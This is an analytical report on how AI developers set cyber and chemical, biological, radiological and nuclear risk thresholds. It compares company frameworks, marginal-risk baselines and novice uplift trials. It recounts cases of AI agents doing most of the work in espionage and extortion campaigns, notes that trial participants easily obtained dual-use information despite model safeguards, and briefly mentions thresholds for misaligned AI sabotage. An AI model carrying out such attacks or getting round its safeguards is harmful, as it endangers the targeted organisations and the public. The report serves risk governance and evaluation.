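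Comparing a new model with existing ones shows what the new one adds. If criminals can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere, withholding one more model will not stop many of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also acknowledges that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives.

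The trouble is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose 100 teams attempt a harmless exercise that stands in for the grid attack, and five succeed without AI. A developer will accept a model that adds no more than five successes to the number achieved with the best model already available. Each new model adds four:

| Model | Teams that succeed | Increase over previous model | Increase over no AI |
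|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | | |
| Model 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| Model 3 | 17 | 4 | 12 |
| Model 4 | 21 | 4 | 16 |
| Model 5 | 25 | 4 | 20 |

All five models pass, even though five times as many teams now succeed. If the developer had kept the no-AI baseline, Model 2 would have exceeded the limit. Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, in which each model looks safe enough by itself but the total risk becomes unacceptable.

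Risk creeps up faster if the developer states its limit as a percentage. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 20% multiply it by more than six, and Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

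### What developers say in reply

Developers object that a fixed baseline doesn't account for what everyone else is doing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it could put a careful company at a disadvantage if rivals use weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to keep to it without common standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If an equally capable rival model will help anyone who asks, a company whose own model refuses strictly may lose customers and protect very few people.

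*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 organizations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

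Those conditions address part of the criticism, but they are hard to check. A company would have to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and in 2025 Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Williams and colleagues add that total misuse risk stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because the two models may have different strengths. They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

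Other industries use comparative rules too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule allows no increase in risk, whereas a developer that tolerates a small increase with every model can end up accepting a large one overall. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

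The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* attacks marginal-risk reasoning more bluntly. It imagines a laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and other laboratories' carelessness would be a poor excuse for running it. In the discussion of the post, one participant rejected the idea that, with three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers it to 96%, so each can claim a marginal contribution of 3.2 percentage points.

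The two baselines suit different decisions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds for whether a model could enable extreme harm without safeguards from thresholds for whether the company may release it with them. A fixed baseline suits the initial classification, since a model does not become less capable when a rival catches up. Comparison with available models is more relevant to the release decision, because the company needs to know whether stricter safeguards would reduce harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly this way, with a fixed 2023 baseline for assessing capability and an exception for rivals when setting safeguards. The exception can still let total risk rise gradually, so somebody has to track it.

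Meta has moved its baseline in the direction its critics wanted. Its 2025 framework put a model in the top tier only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that rule would have excluded two equally dangerous models from different companies, because each could have enabled the scenario without the other. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, from the Center for AI Policy, criticized the phrase "uniquely enable", on which the rule depended, as narrow and unclear.

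In April 2026, Meta announced a revised framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. For most purposes, the test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and "uniquely enable" applies only to one route into the top tier. To count as new, an outcome must now be impossible with existing tools in a world without general-purpose AI, so an outcome that a competitor's chatbot already makes possible can still count as new. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to company frameworks, records that Meta also changed the rule for its second-highest tier from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

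Meta had to apply the new wording in July 2026, when its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* stated that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the second-highest tier for both cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

### Harms the method can miss

Working backwards protects only against outcomes and routes that somebody thought of. Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario, and it holds regular exercises to look for new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Meta was the only company to commit to scanning for novel risks after releasing a model. Meta also keeps the detailed steps of its scenarios private to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot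 check whether the company has found the right obstacle.

Scenarios also tend to assume a human mix of abilities, but models' abilities are uneven. A person who can take control of a grid's equipment can usually also plan a week's work, whereas a model might find software flaws faster than any expert and still lose track of a simple plan. Such a model could fail a test of the whole attack but still give skilled criminals the one ability they lacked. Criminals could also use one model for grid expertise and another for writing code, even if neither would cross the threshold alone.

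Raman and colleagues recommend testing how models work together and leaving a margin of safety. They suggest a threshold as low as halfway to human expert level for a model whose weights will be public, because the developer cannot withdraw the model later. But a wide margin would also restrict models that pose little danger.

The method is even harder to apply to many small attacks whose losses can add up to a catastrophe. Meta's criteria require harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy, and the company handles gradual harms through its other safety processes. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of a threat that might be self-limiting, because early losses would push banks to invest in better detection. This is plausible for banks, which have the money and the motive, but less so for small hospitals and town councils, which may be unable to afford better defences even after an attack.

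A threshold for this kind of harm would need to account for the cost of an attack as well as whether it succeeds. If a model cuts the cost of an ordinary attack from $10,000 to $100, a skilled gang gains no new technical ability but can afford a hundred times as many attacks.

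## Where the line has been drawn for cyberattacks

Most AI companies set their cyber thresholds at the point where a model can either enable people with little training to carry out serious attacks or carry out a whole attack by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds that six of its members had in January 2026 and finds an emerging consensus on these two abilities. The companies agree much less about how capable a model must be to reach the top tier.

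### The thresholds side by side

The table below paraphrases the thresholds of eight companies. Google DeepMind's comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, and Anthropic's from its scaling policy of July 2026. OpenAI's dates from 2025. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon were current in January 2026, and Meta's come from its 2025 framework, which it has since revised. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), includes two smaller developers in its comparison: Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a software flaw.

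| Company | Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove existing limits on the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits, with no human intervention; or devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal |
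| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Three outcomes, not ranked | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish; or find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them; or cause widespread economic damage through long-running scams |
| Microsoft | High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days |
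| Microsoft | Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws; or enable well-funded experts to use novel strategies against hardened targets |
| Amazon | Critical | Help a moderately skilled person find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Magic | Critical | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold, among other criteria |
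| G42 | One level | Automate powerful attacks on secured or unsecured targets in a way that could cause critical damage |
| Anthropic | None in its scaling policy | Its cyber tiers are in a separate compliance framework |

Three of these companies and Magic call their top tier Critical, but they mean different things by it. A model might help a computer science graduate find a new flaw in a popular file-sharing program and then automate the attack, with the graduate still having to choose the program and correct the model when it gets stuck. This model would reach Amazon's Critical level, which requires only a moderately skilled user and a new, valuable flaw. It would fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires the model to work without human intervention, though it might well be High. Microsoft would probably rate it High too, since its examples for that level include new chains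 of zero-days.

Microsoft's High and Critical levels also overlap. A model that enables a low-skilled person to discover a new chain of zero-days matches Microsoft's example of High, but it also meets one of the conditions for Critical because it has helped that person find and exploit major flaws. Microsoft would have to decide which description fits better.

Google DeepMind's threshold is the most general. It requires only that the extra harm be severe compared with a world without generative AI, and doesn't specify the attacker, target or method. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, welcomes the lower levels but criticizes the company for not explaining the difference between "significant" and "severe"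 harm. The criticism concerns weapons, but the cyber threshold depends just as much on the word "severe".

Anthropic's policy previously described a cyber capability, defined as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Jackson and colleagues list that capability's risk level as not applicable. The threshold table in the July 2026 policy has no entry for cyberattacks. Two of its four entries cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one covers automated research. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in that policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and few cyberattacks would qualify.

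Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and other laws. The company says the framework includes a tiered system for rating models on cyber offence and other risks. Jackson and colleagues report that the framework treats an attack's novelty, persistence and degree of automation as possible additions to the criteria in the scaling policy. Anthropic therefore has a cyber threshold in the framework, which the law requires it to publish, but not in its voluntary policy. This gives the threshold some protection because Anthropic cannot quietly stop publishing a framework, though SB 53 does not specify where companies must set their thresholds.

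### What separates the top tier from the one below

OpenAI's scale is the easiest to analyze because its High and Critical levels each have one condition about finding flaws and another about running attacks. Critical involves better-protected targets, newer methods, a wider range of systems and less human guidance than High.

A hardened target is a system whose owners have closed the usual ways in. They install software updates promptly, require a second proof of identity besides a password, limit what each employee can access and watch the network for intruders. A small business may do none of this. If it runs software with a flaw that the manufacturer fixed a year ago, an attacker can look up the flaw and use it.

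Meta gives the most concrete description of a hardened target: a corporate network with every update installed and multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity) in use. OpenAI requires "reasonably hardened" targets at High and "hardened" ones at Critical, without defining the difference. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on security best practices. The standard also changes over time. If defenders start using AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems, hardened systems will become harder to break into, and a model that meets the threshold one year might not meet it two years later.

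Novel attacks and hardened targets usually appear together in thresholds because manufacturers can fix the flaws they know about. Everyone who installs a fix is safe from attacks that use that flaw. A zero-day is a flaw with no fix yet, so even a careful owner is exposed. To break into a fully updated system, an attacker needs a zero-day or a way around the software, such as a stolen password or an employee who can be fooled.

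An attacker often needs more than one zero-day because modern software has several layers of protection. The attacker may need one flaw to take over a web browser and another to get from the browser into the rest of the computer. Security specialists call this combination an exploit chain. One of Meta's threat scenarios specifies flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find.

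A strategy can also be novel without using a new flaw. OpenAI gives the example of new methods of "command-and-control", the hidden channel an attacker uses to send orders to hijacked computers. Defenders look for channels they know about, so a new one may go unnoticed for longer. OpenAI argues that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are scarce and hard to predict.

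OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to succeed in many systems and with flaws of all severity levels. Specialists rate flaws by what they let an attacker do. A minor flaw might reveal which version of a program is running, while a severe one might give the attacker control of the whole machine. A model might find one zero-day by luck, or because a program was badly written, but a model that succeeds across that range has a general skill, and its user can move on to the next target when defenders fix the last flaw. OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many", so ten successes in 50 attempts might or might not meet the threshold.

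To attack a company, an attacker gathers information about the target, gets into one computer, obtains more privileges on it, moves through the network and steals or damages something. A model at the High level can automate all of these stages, and one at the Critical level can also plan the attack without human guidance. For example, someone could tell it to steal a company's designs and leave the rest to the model.

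A large espionage campaign in 2025 shows how fine this distinction can be. Jackson and colleagues recount Anthropic's investigation of a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI system did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The system found flaws, moved through networks and took data from technology companies and government agencies. A strict reading of "without human intervention" would exclude this campaign, because people did the remaining 10 to 20%. But those people could have been approving each new target, which takes a minute, or solving technical problems that had stopped the model. A model that needed people only to approve targets would be far more dangerous, though the percentage might be the same.

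Full automation is a large step because a shortage of skilled people would no longer limit the number of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fully automated system could also work continuously, against many targets at once.

### Vague words and missing numbers

Jackson and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have made the most detailed criticism of these thresholds. They object first to words such as "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably". A developer that wants to release a model can interpret these words in its own favor, and its interpretation can shift as models improve. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate in a simulated attack from 10% to 15%. One company could call that a meaningful increase because the rate rose by half, while another could dismiss it as only five percentage points.

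Members of the Frontier Model Forum use these words for cyberattacks without defining them, as they do for biological weapons, and the forum concedes that this may make their thresholds hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds.

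The 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework rated a model Medium for cybersecurity if it made operators more productive by a set amount, such as more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. A model that cut a professional's time on such a task from ten hours to four would have met this threshold. Anyone who could time enough professionals could have repeated the test. OpenAI dropped the numerical threshold in April 2025, when it abolished the Medium level.

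Dropping the twofold figure made little difference to what OpenAI could release, because the draft already allowed the release of Medium models. A twofold time saving would also be a poor threshold for the top tier, since an ordinary coding assistant might achieve it and it would help people who defend networks as well. OpenAI could still have measured time saved and set a higher number, but it replaced the figure with descriptions.

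Magic's 2024 policy gives an example of a higher numerical threshold, a tenfold cut in the cost of finding a usable zero-day in a popular phone system. If an expert team spends an average of $500,000 (an invented figure), a model would cross the threshold by bringing the cost down to $50,000. Magic also describes a talented undergraduate who, working for three months and spending $1 million on computing, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget, which most other companies leave open. But "substantial" is as vague as "meaningful", and applying the cost threshold would require an estimate of what zero-days cost without the model.

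Meta also used cost. In two of its scenarios, the model had to do the job for significantly less than the black-market price of the same service, or in a short time. This ties the threshold to a price that investigators can observe, at least roughly, but "significantly less" again lets Meta decide how large the saving must be.

### Yes-or-no lines and unnamed attackers

Another objection is that the thresholds are yes-or-no, while language models often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model gets into a well-protected network in one attempt out of 20, and each attempt costs $500. An attacker who spent $10,000 on 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. Whether this model "can" break into the network depends on the attacker's budget and the defenders' alertness. Meta at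 least asks for reliable success, both in exploiting zero-days and in the expert-level hacking exercises that it links to network break-ins.

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing these lines with probabilities calculated using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes and their likelihoods. A company will still need a cut-off, because it must either release a model or hold it back. But with probabilities, a developer could see a model approaching the line. With a yes-or-no description, a model that succeeds in 4% of attempts may look the same as one that never succeeds.

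The same paper finds that companies often don't make clear who is using the model. A test with a novice user might show little danger, even though an expert could get much more out of the same system. This criticism applies mainly to thresholds about how much a model helps people. If the model needs only a broad goal, as in OpenAI's second Critical condition, the user's skill matters much less. The model's tools still matter, and OpenAI addresses them in its first Critical condition by specifying a "tool-augmented model".

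The Frontier Model Forum found that its members focus on how AI could help people with little skill. They generally say less about elite groups such as state hacking units, even though those groups could do the most damage. Microsoft is an exception because it has a clause about well-resourced experts. The forum suggests that elite groups may gain less from AI at first because they already have the skills. That is plausible for a single operation, but a unit with 50 experts would gain a great deal from a model that did the work of 500.

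### The case against novelty

The most consequential criticism is that companies pay too much attention to new and spectacular attacks. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues cited Meta's scenario of a complete break-in to a fully updated network, which they called a low-probability event. They feared that such thresholds would miss gradual improvements in ordinary attacks, which might do more to shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

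Half of this argument no longer holds. By September 2026, OpenAI had judged that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical definition. The capability that had seemed remote in January was therefore on sale within nine months, and companies were right to prepare for it.

According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

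These attacks therefore fell outside the top-tier descriptions in two ways, since the methods were familiar and the victims were mostly not hardened. The company thresholds give very different answers for a model that makes such attacks cheap:

| Threshold | Would the model cross it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | No. It requires hardened targets, and either zero-days or novel strategies. |
| OpenAI, High | Probably, if the model removes a limit on how many attacks people can carry out. |
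| Google DeepMind | Yes, if the additional attacks add up to severe harm. |
| Meta, 2025 | Only if the attacks are scams that cause widespread damage. |
| Microsoft, Critical | Possibly, if an old flaw that the victim never fixed counts as "major". |
| Amazon | No. The flaws must be new. |
| Magic | Probably not. Its cost test covers zero-days and critical infrastructure. |
| G42 | Yes, if the damage is critical, because unsecured targets count. |
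| Anthropic's scaling policy | It has no cyber threshold. |

Google DeepMind's threshold is the vaguest, but it is among the best at catching this harm because it depends on the damage an attack does rather than the technique it uses. When a company describes a sophisticated attack more precisely, it leaves out more unsophisticated ones. Magic's policy has the clearest number in the table, but that number would not reflect a hundredfold fall in the cost of breaking into a small business such as a dental practice.

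The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Even if the share of flaws that attackers use stays at 1.4%, the number rises when the total doubles. A total of 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers used, compared with fewer than about 700 the year before. Defenders would have roughly twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with, and would have to find them among twice as many harmless ones. The steady share does count against the more alarming possibility that AI would let attackers exploit a much larger fraction of all the flaws found. The rise in recorded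 flaws is also partly good news, because a manufacturer can fix a flaw only after someone has reported it.

### Whether the top tier should cover ordinary attacks

There is a reasonable case for leaving these attacks out of the top tier. Its restrictions are the strictest, so it makes sense to save them for attacks that careful owners cannot stop. Owners can protect themselves from familiar attacks by installing updates, but no update exists for a zero-day that the manufacturer hasn't heard of. OpenAI's High level is partly meant for the growing volume of existing attacks, so they belong one tier down on its scale.

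Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organizations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. If all 17 had paid the maximum, the total would have been $8.5 million. It would take about 118 such campaigns to reach the $1 billion threshold in California's law, leaving aside the cost of repairs and lost business. That many campaigns is conceivable if the tools are cheap, but the British agency reported a rise in attacks without giving a total for the damage. The evidence from autumn 2026 shows that familiar attacks have become more common, but not that they have become catastrophic.

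The defence depends on the lower tier working, which is hard to ensure because of where the attackers got their models. A developer can make reselling harder by tightening its checks on accounts, but it can't take back an open model that people have already downloaded. In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers of open models, had neither published a safety framework nor signed a voluntary commitment to do so. Moving OpenAI's Critical threshold would not have affected attacks that used models like theirs.

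The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to count cumulative help, where a model gives a little help to each of many novices and the total upsets the balance between attackers and defenders. Testers could measure this by extending Magic's cost test to ordinary targets. They could build a set of simulated small-business networks with typical weaknesses, such as software that hasn't been updated for a year, and record what it costs a model to break into each one. A tenfold fall in the average cost would then raise the model's tier, even if the model used only well-known methods.

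Such a test would cover the harm that the British agency described, but also many useful products. Criminals want a program that cheaply finds missing updates across thousands of small businesses, and a company that looks after those businesses' computers would buy the same program. If every such model went into the top tier, developers would face pressure to relax that tier's restrictions, including for models that can break into a well-defended power company. A separate threshold for volume, one tier below the top, would avoid that.

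## Where the line has been drawn for weapons

Companies usually set two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can help a novice make a known weapon, and the upper one when it can help experts create a new and more dangerous weapon. Most of the detail in these thresholds concerns biology.

### The wording in late 2026

The table below paraphrases four companies' thresholds. OpenAI's date from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. The Amazon entry follows *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which a team led by Amazon researchers broke the requirements of company frameworks into testable parts.

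| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, connected to equipment, make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish with no human intervention |
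| Anthropic | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | Critical Capability Level: help the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
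| Amazon | None | Critical: give expert-level instruction, materially better than public sources, that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |

Amazon's Critical level is close to OpenAI's High level, because both describe a model that could enable a novice to make a weapon. Google DeepMind's top level also concerns people with limited resources, and the company has no separate threshold for help to experts or states. Of these four companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their upper threshold for new weapons or for work that now requires rare expertise.

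In May 2026 OpenAI repeated its two thresholds almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3 of its governance framework, and added a lower tier with examples. A model can give step-by-step procedures with specific figures and still be in Tier 1. It reaches Tier 2 when its help resembles working directly with a specialist and lets a novice fix what goes wrong. The Tier 2 threshold therefore depends on whether a novice would succeed with the instructions, which a tester cannot determine by reading them.

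OpenAI gives the example of a Critical threat comparable to "a novel CDC Class A biological agent". Class A is the most dangerous category used by the CDC, the US public health agency, and includes smallpox, plague, anthrax, botulism and Ebola. OpenAI says the comparison refers to high mortality and ease of transmission, but anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. Anthropic sets its upper threshold at a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people. A new agent as deadly as anthrax but no more contagious might therefore meet OpenAI's Critical threshold but not Anthropic's upper one.

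The two companies also treat automation differently. A model that could run a laboratory by itself and produce a known, regulated agent would be Critical under OpenAI's second condition. Anthropic's upper threshold covers only novel weapons, so that ability alone would not meet it.

Anthropic describes the people involved more precisely. Its "well-resourced team" has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, but lacks specialists of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The baseline is what such a team could do with the best AI models of 2023.

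None of the lower thresholds specifies how many novices must succeed. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the necessary background, that is the difference between 100 potential attackers and a million. Amazon's requirement that the non-expert succeed "reliably" suggests a larger share, but a company that waits for reliable success will act only after some novices can already succeed.

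### Why biology comes first

Biological weapons could kill the most people, because a contagious disease spreads far beyond the place of the attack, while a chemical agent harms only the people exposed to it. The religious group Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed just over a dozen people.

OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results to grade the combined category. This saves effort but could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology.

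Biology also requires practical skill that is hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells alive for weeks without contaminating them. A model can explain a procedure perfectly to someone who then carries it out badly. The main uncertainty about the lower threshold is therefore whether a model can make up for missing practice.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material. OpenAI notes that fissile material and specialized equipment are hard to obtain and that much of the necessary information is secret. Better advice would not supply the material or equipment, and a private company cannot fully study the risk without access to classified information. OpenAI therefore treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for research and sets no High or Critical level for them. If a model could meaningfully help with either, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards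 in consultation with the US government.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry use such material, so it is easier to find than the fissile material needed for a nuclear weapon, but the likely death toll is much lower. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died. The clean-up was long and expensive, so a radiological attack might more readily qualify as extreme because of its cost than because of its death toll. Anthropic has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, whereas Google DeepMind and Amazon cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single sentence.

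### What the trials found

Three trials published in 2026 measured uplift by giving novices very different tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had them work in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave them problems to solve on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Gupta and colleagues asked them to write attack plans, which experts graded.

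| Trial | Sample | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written plans for attacks with each kind of CBRN weapon | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

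The laboratory trial comes closest to what an attacker would have to do. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocols and had to work out which materials to use. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

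With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If the true success rates were 5% without a model and 10% with one, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, meaning that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

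The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

On computer-based tasks, the effect was far larger. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which the study could compare the two groups. The experts had internet access but no AI, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty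 getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

The sample was small, however. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each.

The attack-plan trial had the most participants and the strictest definition of uplift. One group planned without a model, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. The graders did not know who had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

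Experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological ones, yet the model did not meet the standard for material uplift in either field. Tests in which experts grade only a model's answers can therefore be misleading, because a model can explain a subject as well as a professor without improving on what a motivated person would find with a search engine.

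Radiological weapons were the only field with material uplift, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for them. A biological attack could still kill far more people, but the result suggests that companies should test all four fields before deciding which ones need thresholds.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the graders had to guess whether they would work. The laboratory results give a reason to doubt such guesses, because most people with good sources and weeks of practice still failed. All three trials studied novices, so they provide little evidence on whether a model could help an experienced team create a new weapon, which is the risk OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper thresholds address.

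### How large an increase should count

In place of words such as "meaningful", Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley recommend figures for what they call an intolerable risk. A model would cross the threshold if it met any one of these conditions at any relevant stage of an attack:

| What testers measure | Recommended threshold |
|---|---|
| An attacker's chance of success | An increase of at least 25 percentage points |
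| The accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, on a scale of 0 to 100 | An increase of at least 25 points |
| Performance compared with experts | Closing at least half the gap between novices and experts, if that is an improvement of at least 10 points |

The figures are meant to identify a model before it becomes severely dangerous. Raman and colleagues compare them with two thresholds that Anthropic used in earlier tests: a 25% increase in accuracy and, more seriously, a non-expert reaching expert level. They set their own threshold near the first. They would apply it even when an attacker seems unlikely to obtain the materials, because estimates of that likelihood are unreliable.

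A threshold of 25 percentage points is lenient when success is rare. If a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 25%, the number of successful attacks in 1,000 attempts would rise from 10 to 250, but the model would pass because the increase is only 24 points. It would fail the comparison with experts if experts succeeded 40% of the time, because 25% is above 20.5%, the halfway point between 1% and 40%. But a developer that measured only the attacker's chance of success could report that its model was below the threshold.

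In the laboratory trial, models appeared to help most with growing cells, where the success rate was 68.8% with them and 55.3% without. That difference of 13.5 points is well short of the 25-point threshold. For the whole sequence of core tasks, a model could have tripled the success rate from about 5% to 15% and still stayed under the threshold, because the increase would be only 10 points.

A ratio alone is also not enough, because the same ratio can reflect very different absolute gains. If novices in the computer-based trial had started at 5% accuracy, a 4.16-fold improvement would have taken them to 21%, a rise of 16 percentage points, whereas from 15% it would have taken them to 62%, a rise of 47 points.

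The two sets of criteria can also give different results for the same plan. An improvement of two points on a ten-point scale is large enough for Gupta and colleagues, who require one point, but too small for Raman and colleagues, who require two and a half. A company that adopts a number therefore also needs to specify the measure and the starting level. For catastrophes that are now very unlikely, it would also help to limit how many times more likely a model can make them.

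### Which models have crossed the thresholds

In most known cases, a company treated its model as past the lower threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI has done so "even in the absence of direct evidence". It first applied its High safeguards for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. Anthropic was similarly uncertain about Claude Opus 4 when it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials had shown notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, though they say earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants. Meta also based its July 2026 decision about Muse Spark 1.1 on what it could not rule out.

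This caution is sensible when a wrong answer could lead to thousands of deaths and better evidence takes months to gather. But it also means the public can no longer tell from a High rating whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

Amazon's unreleased model is an exception, because it exceeded the criteria for radiological weapons in a controlled trial. Amazon then added training against the dangerous requests and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria on a second test. Safeguards like these would not lower a model's level on OpenAI's scale.

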